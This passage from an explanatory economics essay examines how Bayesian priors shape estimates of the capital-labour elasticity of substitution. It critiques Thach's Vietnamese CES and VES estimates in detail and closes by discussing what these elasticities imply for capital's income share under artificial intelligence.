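
A σ of 0.5 means θ = 1 and a σ of 1.25 means θ = −0.2, a difference of 1.2. In the first row, the data provide no information to distinguish these values, so the model's estimate of σ comes from the prior.

The approximation is accurate only near the average firm and near σ = 1, so it causes errors when firms differ widely in capital per worker. For the firm with four times the average capital per worker, it gives a gap of 27 per cent, while the exact CES function gives 22. Kmenta knew that the error could be large, and *What determines the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor?* (Knoblach and Stöckl, 2019) lists three later simulation studies that found the method usually unreliable for estimating σ. There is less reason to use the approximation in a Bayesian model, because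 the simulation can handle the exact function.

### Two priors, two answers

Some priors determine whether σ is above or below one before any data are used. An exponential prior on θ, for example, allows only positive values, so σ = 1/(1+θ) must be below one. A normal prior on ln σ centred at zero instead gives equal probability to values of σ above and below one.

Suppose the data give an estimate of θ = −0.2 (σ = 1.25) with a standard error of 0.5. The table compares a prior that treats all positive values of θ as equally likely with a normal prior on ln σ that has a standard deviation of 0.5. It then repeats the comparison with a hundred times as much data, which cuts the standard error to 0.05.

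| Data | Prior | Central estimate of σ | Probability that σ exceeds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | θ positive | 0.75 | 0% |
| Original sample | ln σ centred at zero | 1.09 | 59% |
| 100 times larger | θ positive | 0.99 | 0% |
| 100 times larger | ln σ centred at zero | 1.25 | over 99.9% |

With the first prior, no amount of data can produce a σ above one. The estimates cluster just below one, and the large sample gives a very precise estimate of 0.99. A reader who did not know the prior would take that as strong support for Cobb–Douglas.

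Priors that look impartial can also favour values of σ on one side of one. If a researcher treats all values of θ between −1 and 9 as equally likely, σ can be anything from 0.1 upwards, but only a tenth of the probability is on values above one. A very wide normal prior on ln σ doesn't solve this either. With a standard deviation of 2, it gives a 29 per cent chance that σ exceeds 3, though hardly anyone believes σ is that high for capital in general.

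A prior that gives equal probability to elasticities below and above one is debatable. Only about a fifth of the published estimates that Gechert and colleagues collected are above one, and publication bias probably inflates that fraction. A researcher could reasonably choose a prior that favours values below one, as long as it gives some probability to values above one. Running the model with several priors shows whether the estimate depends on that choice.

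### A firm's own productivity or its own elasticity

Some packing plants produce more than others with the same machines and workers, perhaps because they have better managers. A mixed-effects model can give each firm its own starting level:

ln(Y/L) = ln γ + u_i + δk − ½θδ(1−δ)k² + error

The term u_i, called a random intercept, is firm i's lasting productivity advantage or disadvantage. The model assumes that these terms follow a bell curve centred on zero and estimates its width. Including them keeps differences in how well plants are run from distorting the estimated bend in the production curve. With several years of data on each firm, the estimate of θ then depends largely on whether an extra machine per worker adds less output at plants that already have many than at plants that have few.

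This equation has only one θ, so all firms share the same σ. Therefore, even with thousands of firm-specific parameters, the model cannot show whether some firms have a σ above one and others below.

Using random intercepts also requires assuming that a firm's productivity is unrelated to its capital per worker. That is doubtful, since well-run firms tend to invest more, and the estimated effect of capital will then include some of the effect of good management. A common remedy is to add each firm's average k to the equation as an explanatory variable.

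To let σ vary, the model has to give each unit its own elasticity:

ln σ_i = μ + v_i

μ is the average of ln σ, and v_i is unit i's deviation from that average, again drawn from a bell curve whose standard deviation the model estimates. Estimating a separate σ for each firm rarely works, because a firm's capital per worker seldom changes enough in a few years. It works better for industries or countries.

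When σ varies across industries, the probability that the typical σ exceeds one differs from the probability that a given industry's σ does. Suppose the typical industry has a σ of 0.5 and ln σ has a standard deviation of 0.5 across industries. With enough data, the first probability is practically zero. Yet about 8 per cent of industries have a σ above one, and in those industries cheaper machines lower labour's share.

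### Partial pooling

Consider an industry whose own data give a σ of 1.2 with a standard error of 0.4, while the average for all industries is 0.5. A researcher could take the 1.2 at face value, or ignore it and use 0.5 for every industry. Partial pooling is the compromise:

pooled estimate = W × own estimate + (1 − W) × group mean, with W = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the industry's own estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true elasticities across industries. If the true elasticities are similar, τ is small and an outlying estimate is probably noise, so the model pulls it most of the way to the mean. If they differ widely, the model moves an outlying estimate less.

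| Spread between industries (τ) | Weight on own estimate | Pooled σ | Standard error | Probability that σ exceeds one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 100% | 1.20 | 0.40 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 69% | 0.98 | 0.33 | 48% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.18 | 2% |

The industry's own figures are identical in all three rows. The probability falls from 69 to 2 per cent because the belief about the other industries changes.

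The model estimates τ from how much the separate estimates vary beyond what noise would produce. If the standard errors are 0.4, a standard deviation of 0.45 across the estimates implies a τ of about 0.2, because 0.45² − 0.4² is roughly 0.2². A standard deviation of 0.72 implies a τ of 0.6. With only ten industries, chance alone can shift the observed standard deviation by about a quarter in either direction, so τ is often uncertain and its estimate also depends on the prior. A full Bayesian model averages over the plausible values of τ instead of picking one.

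Partial pooling also assumes that, before seeing the data, there was no reason to expect this industry to differ from the rest. That assumption fails for car-making if it uses far more robots than the other industries. Cheng and colleagues' estimate of 3.8 for Chinese robots suggests that such an industry could well have a higher σ, so pulling its estimate towards 0.5 would be a mistake. The modeller can instead let the group mean depend on robots per worker, which pulls the estimate for car-making towards the σ expected for an industry with that many robots.

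Pooling reduces noise but not errors that all the industries share. If differences in workers' skill push every industry's estimate towards one, they push the group mean towards one as well.

### A separate σ for each country

*Estimating Country Heterogeneity in Capital* (Villacorta 2016, Central Bank of Chile working paper) estimates a separate σ for each country in EU KLEMS, a database of output, capital and labour for European and some other rich countries. Most earlier studies of several countries had assumed that σ was the same in every country. Villacorta's estimates are for whole economies, not manufacturing alone.

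The harder part is technology. The relative-price equation contains ln(B/A), the efficiency of labour relative to capital, which nobody observes. In yearly changes, for country i, it is

change in ln(K/L) = σ_i × change in ln(w/r) + (1 − σ_i) × change in ln(B/A)

If ten countries each have twenty years of data, there are 200 such equations. When technology follows its own path in every country, the 200 changes in B/A and ten elasticities are too many unknowns to estimate. Villacorta let technology vary by country and year but tied the countries together with a dynamic factor model. In such a model, part of each country's technical change comes from a common wave, such as the spread of computers. The wave has one value per year, and each country has a loading that measures how strongly it responds. The 20 yearly values, ten loadings and ten elasticities make 40 unknowns for 200 equations.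 The rest of each country's technical change counts as random error.

The estimation had two steps and combined the Gibbs sampler with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Metropolis–Hastings is used for parameters like σ that enter a model in a complicated way and have no standard distribution to draw from. The computer proposes a small change, say from a σ of 0.8 to 0.9. If the new value has a higher posterior probability, the computer moves to it. If the new value is only 40 per cent as probable, the computer moves with a 40 per cent chance and otherwise stays. Over many repetitions, it visits each value in proportion to its posterior probability.

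The average σ was 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.23 across countries. If the elasticities follow a bell curve, about a third of the countries have a σ above one. That fraction would be smaller if some of the 0.23 is estimation error. If the estimation error had a standard deviation of 0.2, the true spread would be about 0.11, and only about a fifth of the countries would be above one. Biased technical change was the main cause of labour's falling share in most countries, and Villacorta found that growth in capital per worker, or cheaper investment goods, also mattered in some.

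These estimates rely far more on data than the Bolivian one. In Bolivia the prior was placed directly on σ, and the nine observations could not override it. In the country panel, σ can differ between countries, and the crucial assumption is about technology. That assumption is weaker than neutral technical change or a steady trend, but it serves the same purpose.

### Why the probability depends on beliefs about technology

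A Bayesian model mainly adds the probability that σ exceeds one, which is more useful than a test of whether an estimate differs significantly from one. But Diamond, McFadden and Rodríguez's impossibility theorem applies to Bayesian models too.

In the earlier example of an economy with a rising relative wage, a σ of 1.25 with neutral technical change fitted the data exactly, and so did a σ of 0.5 with labour's efficiency growing 3 per cent a year faster than capital's. Suppose two researchers consider only these two explanations and think the two values of σ equally likely. One expects roughly neutral technical change and gives the yearly bias a normal prior centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The other centres the same prior at 3.

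Since both explanations fit the data equally well, the priors alone determine how probable each one is. The first researcher ends up with a 75 per cent probability that σ is 1.25, and the second with 25 per cent, even though both run the simulation correctly and pass every convergence check. Another fifty years of the same kind of data would not bring these probabilities any closer.

Noda and Kyo (2011), in *Bayesian Estimation of the CES Production Function*, show how much estimates can depend on such assumptions. They estimated σ for Taiwan and South Korea from about fifty years of data on output, capital and labour. Their prior assumed only that technology changes smoothly, with each year's change close to the last, which is more flexible than assuming a steady trend. But capital and labour moved so closely together that Noda and Kyo did not expect meaningful results from estimating the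 efficiency of both at once. They therefore fitted one model in which only capital's efficiency changed and another in which only labour's did, and combined the two by Bayesian model averaging.

The estimates of σ are above one, at 1.10 for Taiwan and 1.18 for South Korea. But neither model allows both efficiencies to change, a restriction almost nobody would defend for either economy. Noda and Kyo treat technology in a Bayesian way, but they chose the σ that fitted best instead of simulating its posterior, so their method gives no probability that σ is above one.

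Estimates for Spain help test how far Villacorta's approach avoids the problem. Villacorta's estimate for Spain is above one, according to Cutanda (2022), in *The elasticity of substitution and labor-saving innovations in the Spanish regions*. Cutanda estimated a single σ for 17 Spanish regions, using data from 1964 to 2013. Fitting the production function alone, with neutral technical change, gave a σ between 0.23 and 0.32. Estimating it together with the demand equations for capital and labour, and allowing biased technical change, also gave a σ below one. Of the other earlier studies that Cutanda lists, two found a σ above one for Spain and two found lower values, of 0.13 and about 0.5.

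Villacorta and Cutanda agree, surprisingly, that the efficiency of Spanish labour fell, but the implications for labour's share are opposite. For a given amount of capital and labour, less efficient workers lower labour's share if σ is above one and raise it if σ is below one.

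## Vietnamese manufacturers: below one and above one from the same data

In 2020, Nguyen Ngoc Thach of the Banking University in Ho Chi Minh City published two estimates of σ for Vietnam that fall on opposite sides of one, although both use the same 1,974 observations of 227 companies. In *How to Explain When the ES Is Lower Than One?*, Thach fitted a CES function and got a θ of 1.9, which means a σ of about 0.34. In *The Variable Elasticity of Substitution Function and Endogenous Growth*, Thach fitted a function whose σ changes with capital per worker, and concluded that σ is above one. Thach inferred slowing growth from the first estimate and the possibility of unlimited growth from the second. The prior in each model excluded the other side of one, so neither estimate is evidence about whether σ in Vietnamese factories is below or above one.

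### The companies and the method

The companies come from various manufacturing industries and are listed on the Ho Chi Minh City and Hanoi stock exchanges. The data cover 2008 to 2018, with an average of just under nine yearly observations per company. Output is net revenue, capital is net fixed assets and labour is the number of employees. The average company had revenue of 1.52 trillion dong, fixed assets of 498 billion dong and 1,186 employees, or about 420 million dong of fixed assets per employee.

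Most Vietnamese studies had used the Cobb–Douglas function, and Thach knew of no CES estimate for the country. Company accounts give output and inputs but not the rental price of capital, so fitting the production function directly was a natural choice. It also lets a researcher compare several functions using the same technique and data. Thach chose Bayesian estimation partly because it gives the probability that a parameter lies in a given range. Including firm intercepts in the CES model was also a good idea.

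The data have weaknesses that no method would remove. Revenue includes the cost of materials, so a steelmaker that buys ore has more revenue per worker than a clothing factory even if its machines add no more value. Thach also used one producer price index to deflate both revenue and fixed assets, so the data would miss any fall in the price of machines relative to other goods. Neither model has a time trend, so both assume that technology did not change for eleven years.

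### The CES model with firm intercepts

A CES function with a separate starting level for each company would normally be

ln Y = b₀ + u_i − (1/θ) ln[δK^(−θ) + (1−δ)L^(−θ)] + error

where b₀ is the intercept and u_i is company i's lasting advantage or disadvantage. In Thach's version, ln K and ln L stand where K and L should be.

The prior on δ treats all values between zero and one as equally likely, and the prior on b₀ is very wide. Thach's prior on θ is gamma(1,1), which is an exponential distribution with a mean of one.

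| Parameter | Posterior mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 1.93 | 0.06 to 5.39 |
| δ | 0.74 | 0.39 to 0.97 |
| Intercept b₀ | 10.93 | 10.72 to 11.16 |
| Variance between companies | 1.41 | 1.17 to 1.70 |
| Variance of the remaining error | 0.146 | 0.137 to 0.156 |

The interval for θ corresponds to a σ between 0.16 and 0.94. Thach took this as confirmation that capital and labour are gross complements, in line with most earlier studies.

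The simulation used a random-walk Metropolis–Hastings algorithm and accepted 60 per cent of the proposed moves, slightly more than the 15 to 50 per cent that Thach cites as optimal. Successive draws resembled each other, so 3,000 of them held as much information as 178 independent draws for θ and 133 for δ. That is enough to estimate the average θ to within about 0.1, but the ends of the interval are less precise. The plots showed no trend, and there is no reason to doubt that the simulation found the model's posterior distribution.

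#### Logarithms inside the function

The intercept shows that Thach estimated the model with the logarithms, so they are not a slip in the printed equation. The check below and the recalculations after it use Thach's published figures, but Thach does not report their results.

1. The average of ln Y is 13.2 and the average of ln K is 11.6. Neither paper gives the average of ln L. If employment follows a lognormal distribution, its mean of 1,186 and standard deviation of 1,793 imply about 6.5.
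2. With K and L themselves in the function, the term in brackets yields a kind of average of K and L, which must lie between the two. Its logarithm for a typical company is therefore at least 6.5, and the intercept can be at most 13.2 − 6.5 = 6.7. At the estimated δ and θ it would be about 6.0.
3. With logarithms in the function, the same formula averages 11.6 and 6.5. At the estimated δ and θ the result is 9.3, whose logarithm is 2.2. The intercept should then be about 13.2 − 2.2 = 11.0.

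The reported intercept is 10.93, and its 95 per cent interval does not come near 6.7.

The 0.34 is therefore the elasticity between the logarithm of capital and the logarithm of labour, which no firm buys or hires. To find the elasticity between capital and labour, start with the ratio of marginal products in the function that Thach fitted:

MPL/MPK = [(1−δ)/δ] × (ln K/ln L)^(1+θ) × (K/L)

Without the middle factor this would be the Cobb–Douglas condition, with σ equal to one. The middle factor rises with capital per worker, but slowly, because logarithms change slowly. That puts σ a little below one:

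σ = 1/[1 + (1+θ)h]

Here h is a weighted average of 1/ln K and 1/ln L, with weights proportional to (1−δ)(ln L)^(−1−θ) and δ(ln K)^(−1−θ) respectively. For the typical company, 1/ln K is 0.086 with a weight of 66 per cent and 1/ln L is 0.154 with a weight of 34 per cent, so h is 0.109. With 1+θ = 2.93, σ is 1/1.32, or about 0.76. Over the 95 per cent interval for θ, with δ unchanged, σ ranges from 0.63 to 0.88.

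Since h is positive, σ is below one for every θ above −1. The function itself therefore also excluded gross substitutes, and a prior that allowed negative values of θ would not have changed this.

The estimate from this function depends on whether capital is measured in millions or billions of dong, whereas in an ordinary CES function δ and γ absorb a change of units. In billions, the logarithm of capital would be negative for the company with the smallest fixed assets (270 million dong), and the function would be undefined. The estimates also imply that a typical company that doubled both its machines and its workforce would raise its revenue by only 8 per cent. The firm intercepts therefore have to account for the difference in revenue between large and small companies, which helps explain why the variance between companies is about three quarters of the total variance of log revenue.

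Thach interprets δ, about 0.73, as the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by one per cent. That is correct only for a Cobb–Douglas function. In the fitted function, output rises by about 0.04 per cent.

### The model in which σ varies

Nagesh Revankar introduced the variable elasticity of substitution, or VES, function in 1971. Thach (2020), in *Macroeconomic Growth in Vietnam Transitioned to Market*, writes it out, following Revankar and a 2005 study by Giannis Karagiannis, Theodore Palivos and Chris Papageorgiou. With γ for efficiency and ν for returns to scale, it is

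Y = γ K^(αν) [L + αβK]^((1−α)ν)

If β is zero, this is a Cobb–Douglas function. If β is positive, each unit of capital does its ordinary work and also counts as αβ extra workers. The ratio of marginal products is

MPL/MPK = [(1−α)/α] × (K/L)/(1 + βK/L)

When K/L rises by one per cent, this ratio rises by 1/(1 + βK/L) per cent. A firm that minimises costs keeps the ratio equal to w/r, so

σ = 1 + βK/L

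which is also the formula that Thach gives. A company with almost no capital has a σ of about one, and σ moves away from one in a straight line as capital per worker grows. A positive β puts every company above one and a negative β puts every company below. The function cannot describe an industry in which small workshops have a low σ and automated plants a high one.

Thach estimated the function with and without the assumption of constant returns to scale. The prior on β was gamma(1,1), the same as for θ in the CES model. The model had no firm intercepts, so it treated one company's nine yearly observations as if they came from nine unrelated companies.

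| | Returns to scale estimated | Constant returns assumed |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.256 | 0.391 |
| β, posterior mean | 0.0264 | 0.0021 |
| β, 95% interval | 0.0040 to 0.1111 | 0.0003 to 0.0061 |
| Returns to scale, ν | 0.82 | 1 |
| Recalculated σ at 420 million dong per worker | 12.1 | 1.9 |
| Recalculated 95% interval for σ | 2.7 to 47.6 | 1.1 to 3.6 |

The last two rows apply the formula to the ratio of average capital to average employment. With estimated returns to scale, this gives σ = 1 + 0.0264 × 420 ≈ 12.1. A typical company, based on the average logarithms of capital and employment rather than the average amounts, has about 165 million dong of capital per worker. Its σ would be about 5.4 with estimated returns to scale and 1.4 in the other version.

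Thach preferred the version with estimated returns to scale because it fitted much better by two standard Bayesian measures. The constant-returns version had almost no posterior probability. But the preferred version's σ of 12 is not believable. In this function the ratio of marginal products can never exceed (1−α)/(αβ), however much capital a firm has, and a company with 420 million dong per worker is already at 92 per cent of that limit. If wages rose by 9 per cent relative to the rental price of capital, the company would replace its entire workforce. In an economy growing by 5 or 6 per cent a year, that could happen within a few years. With the constant-returns β, the relative wage would have to more than double before the company did this.

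In the discussion, Thach infers that σ is above one from a coefficient of 0.26. This is the estimate of α, but the inference should use β, which is a tenth as large. The mistake does not affect the conclusion, because both estimates are positive.

The simulation sampled less efficiently than the one for the CES model. For each of α, β and the intercept, the 5,000 draws were equivalent to only about 60 independent ones. The lowest sampling efficiency was 0.0115, just above the 0.01 that Thach treats as a warning level. With so few independent draws, only one or two lie beyond each end of the 95 per cent interval, so the intervals for σ in the table are approximate.

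Omitting the firm intercepts also makes the estimates look more precise than they are. In the CES model, lasting differences between firms made up about nine tenths of the variation that the inputs did not explain. If the same were true here, the 1,974 observations would hold about as much information as 250 independent ones. The omission could also bias β. If the firms with the most capital per worker are those with expensive materials and therefore high revenue, such as steelmakers, the output curve bends upwards at high capital per worker. The VES function can fit this bend only with a larger β.

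### How much each prior decided

Because the gamma(1,1) prior rules out negative values, the CES model could not produce a σ above one, and the VES model could not produce one below it. The table shows the prior and posterior for σ in each model. For the CES model, σ is 1/(1+θ), as in Thach, and for the VES model it is calculated at 420 million dong per worker.

| Model | σ that the prior allows | Median before the data | Median after the data |
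|---|---|---|---|
| CES with firm intercepts | 0 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| VES, returns to scale estimated | above 1 | 292 | 8.3 |
| VES, constant returns | above 1 | 292 | 1.7 |

The median of the gamma(1,1) distribution is 0.69, which implies a σ of 1/1.69 = 0.59 for the CES and 1 + 0.69 × 420 = 292 for the VES. The VES figure is implausibly high because Thach chose the prior for β without regard to the units of K/L, which are millions of dong per worker. At the average ratio, the prior probability that σ lies between one and two is only about 0.25%.

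The data changed the estimates in both models. In the CES model they made values of θ close to zero less likely but did little to rule out high ones, so the standard deviation of θ rose from 1.0 in the prior to 1.5 in the posterior, whereas data usually narrow a distribution. In the VES model the data lowered σ from 292 to 8.3 or 1.7. The lower ends of the intervals stayed above one, so within this model the observations seem to favour a positive β over a β of exactly zero. They cannot show whether a negative β would have fitted better, because the simulation did not include negative values.

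Thach based the choice of priors on the properties of neoclassical production functions and on earlier studies. But those properties allow any θ above −1, and the CES paper describes the range from −1 to 0 as the case in which capital and labour are substitutes. Earlier estimates justify a prior that leans towards σ below one, but not one that rules out σ above one. For the VES, the earlier studies count against the choice of prior, because Thach's own survey found that most estimates with this function put σ below one.

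### Opposite conclusions about growth

The argument from the CES estimate starts with the weights of capital and labour in output growth. Capital in Vietnam grows faster than labour. When σ is below one, labour's weight rises as capital per worker grows, so the slower-growing input counts for more and output growth slows. If s_L is labour's weight, and g_K and g_L are the growth rates of the inputs, then

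yearly change in output growth = s_L(1−s_L) × [(σ−1)/σ] × (g_K − g_L)²

provided that g_K, g_L and the pace of technical change stay the same. Thach concludes that the growth of Vietnamese companies will tend to fall in the long run.

How quickly output growth slows depends heavily on σ. According to Thach's figures, Vietnam's capital grew by 9.7 per cent a year and its labour force by 1.9 per cent between 1990 and 2019. If capital and labour each have a weight of one half, a σ of 0.34 would lower output growth by about 0.3 percentage points every year, taking it from 6 per cent to zero in about twenty years. With the recalculated σ of 0.76, growth would fall by 0.05 points a year.

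Thach also argues that a higher σ would raise growth, because capital is growing faster than labour and K/L is greater than one. But K/L is 420 in millions of dong per worker and 0.42 in billions, so whether it exceeds one depends on the unit.

In a VES function with constant returns and a positive β, the marginal product of capital never falls below γ(αβ)^(1−α), because part of the capital acts as extra workers. Investment can then keep output per worker growing without technical progress, which is called unbounded endogenous growth. Thach finds from the VES estimate that this is possible in Vietnamese manufacturing, and cites the rapid growth of investment after 2012.

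But the proof needs constant returns, which Thach rejected in favour of a ν of 0.82, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.79 to 0.85. With this ν, output eventually grows in proportion to K^0.82 if the workforce stays the same. Each doubling of capital then lowers its marginal product by about 12 per cent, which therefore falls towards zero. So even if σ were 12, the preferred estimates would not allow unbounded growth through investment alone.

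More capital per worker raises labour's share of income in the CES model and lowers it in the VES model. Yet Thach recommends more investment and more research and development in both papers.

### Thach's later estimates

In the VES paper, Thach notes that the result contradicts the earlier CES estimate but does not attribute the difference to the priors. In the July 2020 paper on the whole Vietnamese economy, Thach observes that β might be negative and replaces the gamma prior with a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The data are national output, capital and labour for 1990 to 2019, split into three decades of ten observations each.

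| Period | β, posterior mean | Standard deviation | Probability that β is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1999 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 91% |
| 2000–2009 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 98% |
| 2010–2019 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 99.9% |

This test also puts σ above one but, like the test on the company data, it is not a fair one. The equation contains the logarithm of L + αβK, which exists only if that sum is positive. Thach measured capital in billions of dollars and labour in millions of workers, so K/L was about 4.6 in 1990 and 39 in 2019. At a K/L of 39 and the estimated α of 0.62, any β below about −0.04 makes the sum negative, which rules out nearly all of the negative half of the prior.

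The posteriors for the first two decades almost exactly match a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one and its negative half removed, which has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60. The function excluded almost all negative values from the prior, and ten observations hardly changed what remained. The data had some influence only in the last decade. The β estimates imply a σ of about 4.6 for 1990 and 37 for 2019.

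Thach reports that the VES outperformed both the CES and the Cobb–Douglas function in a Bayesian comparison on these data. But the VES left returns to scale unrestricted, while the other two imposed constant returns, so its advantage may come from that difference and not from σ.

*How have NESTs grown?* (Thach, 2021) comes closer to addressing the contradiction. It estimates a CES function for each of fifteen emerging economies, with 17 yearly observations per country. For each country, Thach tried two priors on θ, the gamma(1,1) and a uniform distribution from −1 to 1, and kept the one that did better in a Bayesian comparison. The uniform prior makes σ equally likely to be above or below one, but excludes values below 0.5.

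All five countries that kept the gamma prior have a σ below one, as that prior requires. Of the ten that kept the uniform prior, nine have a σ above one, and Vietnam's is the highest at 3.3. The same author's CES estimates for Vietnam are therefore 0.34 with the gamma prior and 3.3 with the uniform prior. The data also differ, but Thach acknowledges that the choice of prior greatly influenced the results of the 2020 papers.

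*Unveiling Vietnam's economic growth dynamics pre-pandemic* (2024) revisits the choice between the Cobb–Douglas, CES and VES functions for Vietnam, this time with a Bayesian hierarchical regression.

### What a new estimate would need

The company data could be more informative than these results suggest. The standard deviation of ln K is 1.64, and that of ln L is probably about 1.1. If the correlation between the two is 0.6, ln(K/L) has a standard deviation of about 1.3, which is wide enough to detect the curvature of the production function. By Kmenta's approximation, the standard error of θ would be roughly 0.2 even if the 1,974 observations were equivalent to only 250 independent ones. That might be enough to distinguish a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 1.25. This rough calculation suggests that it is worth trying again to estimate σ from the existing data.

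A researcher who makes that attempt should put K and L into the function, not their logarithms, and divide each by its sample average. The estimates then don't depend on whether capital is in millions or billions of dong, and δ becomes the capital share of a company with average inputs. The researcher would also do better to subtract materials from revenue or include them as a third input.

The prior should allow σ on both sides of one, as a normal prior on ln σ does. Simulating from the prior before using any data is also worthwhile, and would have revealed the median σ of 292 immediately.

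A common σ for all 227 companies is hard to justify when they range from 17 to almost 20,000 employees and span different industries. Partial pooling would allow a separate σ for each industry, so σ could be above one in some industries and below one in others, which neither the CES nor the VES model permits. The equation should keep the firm intercepts and add each company's average capital per worker.

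None of this would separate substitution from biased technical change. Wage data would help most, because companies in different provinces pay different wages and a researcher could compare them as Raval compared American plants. That comparison requires many plants in many places, and 227 listed companies are too few. Vietnam's enterprise surveys, which covered more than 500,000 firms in 2015 and 2016, are a more promising source.

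## Applying the estimates to artificial intelligence

Estimates of σ from past machinery measure how firms responded when familiar machines got cheaper. Artificial intelligence may also let machines do work that only people could do before, and σ depends on which tasks machines can do. So economists who agree that σ has been below one still disagree about whether capital's share will stay near a third or approach 100 per cent. Shares in this section are fractions of the combined income of capital and labour.

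### The argument that capital will receive all income

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. So far σ has been below one, so the accumulation of capital has tended to lower capital's share.
2. Once AI and robots can do all the work that people do, capital and labour will be gross substitutes.
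3. Capital will keep growing relative to the number of workers, so its share will rise towards 100 per cent.

For the low σ of the past, Trammell and Patel cite Oberfield and Raval's plant estimates and Knoblach and colleagues' survey of American studies. They add some indirect evidence. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Capital's share has also been roughly constant for centuries, which would be a coincidence if machines easily replaced workers. (A σ of exactly one would keep shares constant too, so this is evidence against a high σ but not for a low one.)

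They also point out that inventors mostly try to save labour. If a thousand robots worked alongside a hundred people who did the same job equally well, making the robots 1 per cent better would be worth ten times as much as making the people 1 per cent better. Inventors' focus on saving labour therefore suggests that labour is the bottleneck.

Past estimates cannot confirm that capital and labour will become gross substitutes, because no economy has had machines that do everything people do. If such machines existed, capital and labour would be gross substitutes almost by definition. It is uncertain whether and when AI and robots will reach that level of ability, and Trammell and Patel do not forecast a date.

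Capital's share of income can rise slowly even when σ is above one. The ratio of capital income to labour income grows in proportion to (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ). If capital's share starts at 30 per cent and σ is 1.5, a thousandfold increase in capital per worker (K/L) raises the share to 81 per cent, and a twelve-million-fold increase is needed to raise it to 99 per cent. If σ is 3, the thousandfold increase raises it to 98 per cent.

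### Why capital's share might stop rising

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), a reply to Trammell and Patel, Brian Albrecht accepts that σ has been well below one and finds it plausible that AI will raise it. But Albrecht argues that capital's share can rise without reaching 100 per cent. Labour's share falls to zero only if σ is infinite or if capital grows without limit relative to workers. Unlimited growth requires that one more machine always earns enough to cover its depreciation and reward savers for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 per cent a year. Otherwise capital's share might settle at 50, 60 or 70 per cent, a possibility that Albrecht thinks Trammell and Patel skip.

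In the CES function, when σ is above one, the return on an extra machine falls as machines accumulate but never below s_K^(1/(σ−1)) of its starting value, where s_K is capital's share at the start. Owners always gain by adding another machine if the rental price they need is below this floor. The table shows how far the rental price has to fall relative to the price of output for this to happen, if s_K is 30 per cent and the workforce and technology stay the same.

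| σ | Lowest possible return, as a share of its starting value | Fall in the rental price after which capital grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| 1.5 | 9% | 91% |
| 2 | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 55% | 45% |

If σ is 1.5, an 80 per cent fall in the rental price raises capital's share from 30 to 67 per cent, where it stops. Albrecht's middle case is therefore possible for any σ moderately above one, but not for a σ of 3 after a price fall that large.

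The table also weakens one of Trammell and Patel's arguments about the past. They say that if labour had not been a bottleneck, capital could have sustained growth by itself and each new technology would have sped growth up, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady. That counts against a σ of 2 or 3, but at 1.25 machines would have had to become more than 99 per cent cheaper before capital could have sustained growth by itself.

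Albrecht adds that the progress that makes AI a better substitute for workers also makes last year's AI obsolete, and owners have to recover that loss. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, estimate that the price of AI chips of a given quality fell by about 27 per cent a year from 2013 to 2024. In the earlier example, the owner of a machine that costs 100 needed a yearly rent of 15 when machine prices were steady. If prices fall by 27 per cent a year, the owner needs about 39.

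But this raises the rent only once, by a factor of 2.6, while the price of the machine keeps falling, and three years of such price falls cancel the increase. Obsolescence therefore delays the accumulation of capital more than it limits it. A lasting limit would have to come from something that does not get cheaper, such as land, which Albrecht also mentions.

### Demand for work done by people

Trammell later qualified the argument from the demand side in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Some services, such as concerts, lose part of their value if a machine provides them. Suppose that machine-made goods can give a person at most 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so that people need no human services and like them only mildly. If machine-made goods multiply without limit while the number of workers stays fixed, labour's share still rises to 100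 per cent. Beyond some point, each doubling of machine-made goods more than halves the value of an additional one, so total spending on them falls relative to spending on people.

In this example machines and workers are gross complements for consumers, even though a machine may be a perfect substitute for a worker in making everything else. Comparisons of factories cannot measure consumers' elasticity of substitution, because it depends on what consumers want.

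Trammell still expects labour's share to fall towards zero. Natural resources will stay scarce too and may take a growing share of spending. Armies and litigants can use almost any amount of equipment and legal work, because each side wants more than the other. Time spent on a human performance is time away from machine-made entertainment, which may become far better. Human services also start from a small base, with wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation at less than 0.6 per cent of GDP.

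The economist Alex Imas, of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, is less willing to predict. In an interview with Patel, Imas described an experiment in which people paid much more for a unique art print made by a person than for one made by AI. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print dropped a lot, but the price of the AI print did not. Imas says people may also want a human doctor to deliver a diagnosis in person. Economists do not have enough data on buyers' preferences to say how common such work is.

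Trammell noted in the same interview that nobody has yet fully automated any good, if one counts the labour that goes into its parts and machines. By that measure, capital's share in American computers and electronics has been stable at around 50 per cent.

### When some tasks still need people

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, study what happens while machines can do many tasks but not all. They use a version of the task model and set λ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. At this value every task is what they call a weak link, meaning that even if machines did all the other tasks in unlimited quantities, people's output in the tasks left to them would limit total output.

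λ is not the same as σ. A carmaker with a low λ cannot make up for poor welding with more painting, but it can still hand the welding to robots, and that transfer is part of σ.

In the earlier formula σ = λ + m/s_K, m is the percentage of labour's tasks that firms transfer to machines when the relative wage rises by one per cent. With λ = 0.3 and a capital share of 30 per cent, a σ of 0.6 requires m to be 0.09, and a σ of 1.5 requires 0.36.

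The size of m depends on how many tasks machines can do at almost the same cost as workers. AI could make machines nearly competitive in many new tasks at once, which would raise σ without any change in λ. If machines later took over all of those tasks and could not do the rest, m would shrink and σ would fall back towards 0.3.

#### How much depends on λ

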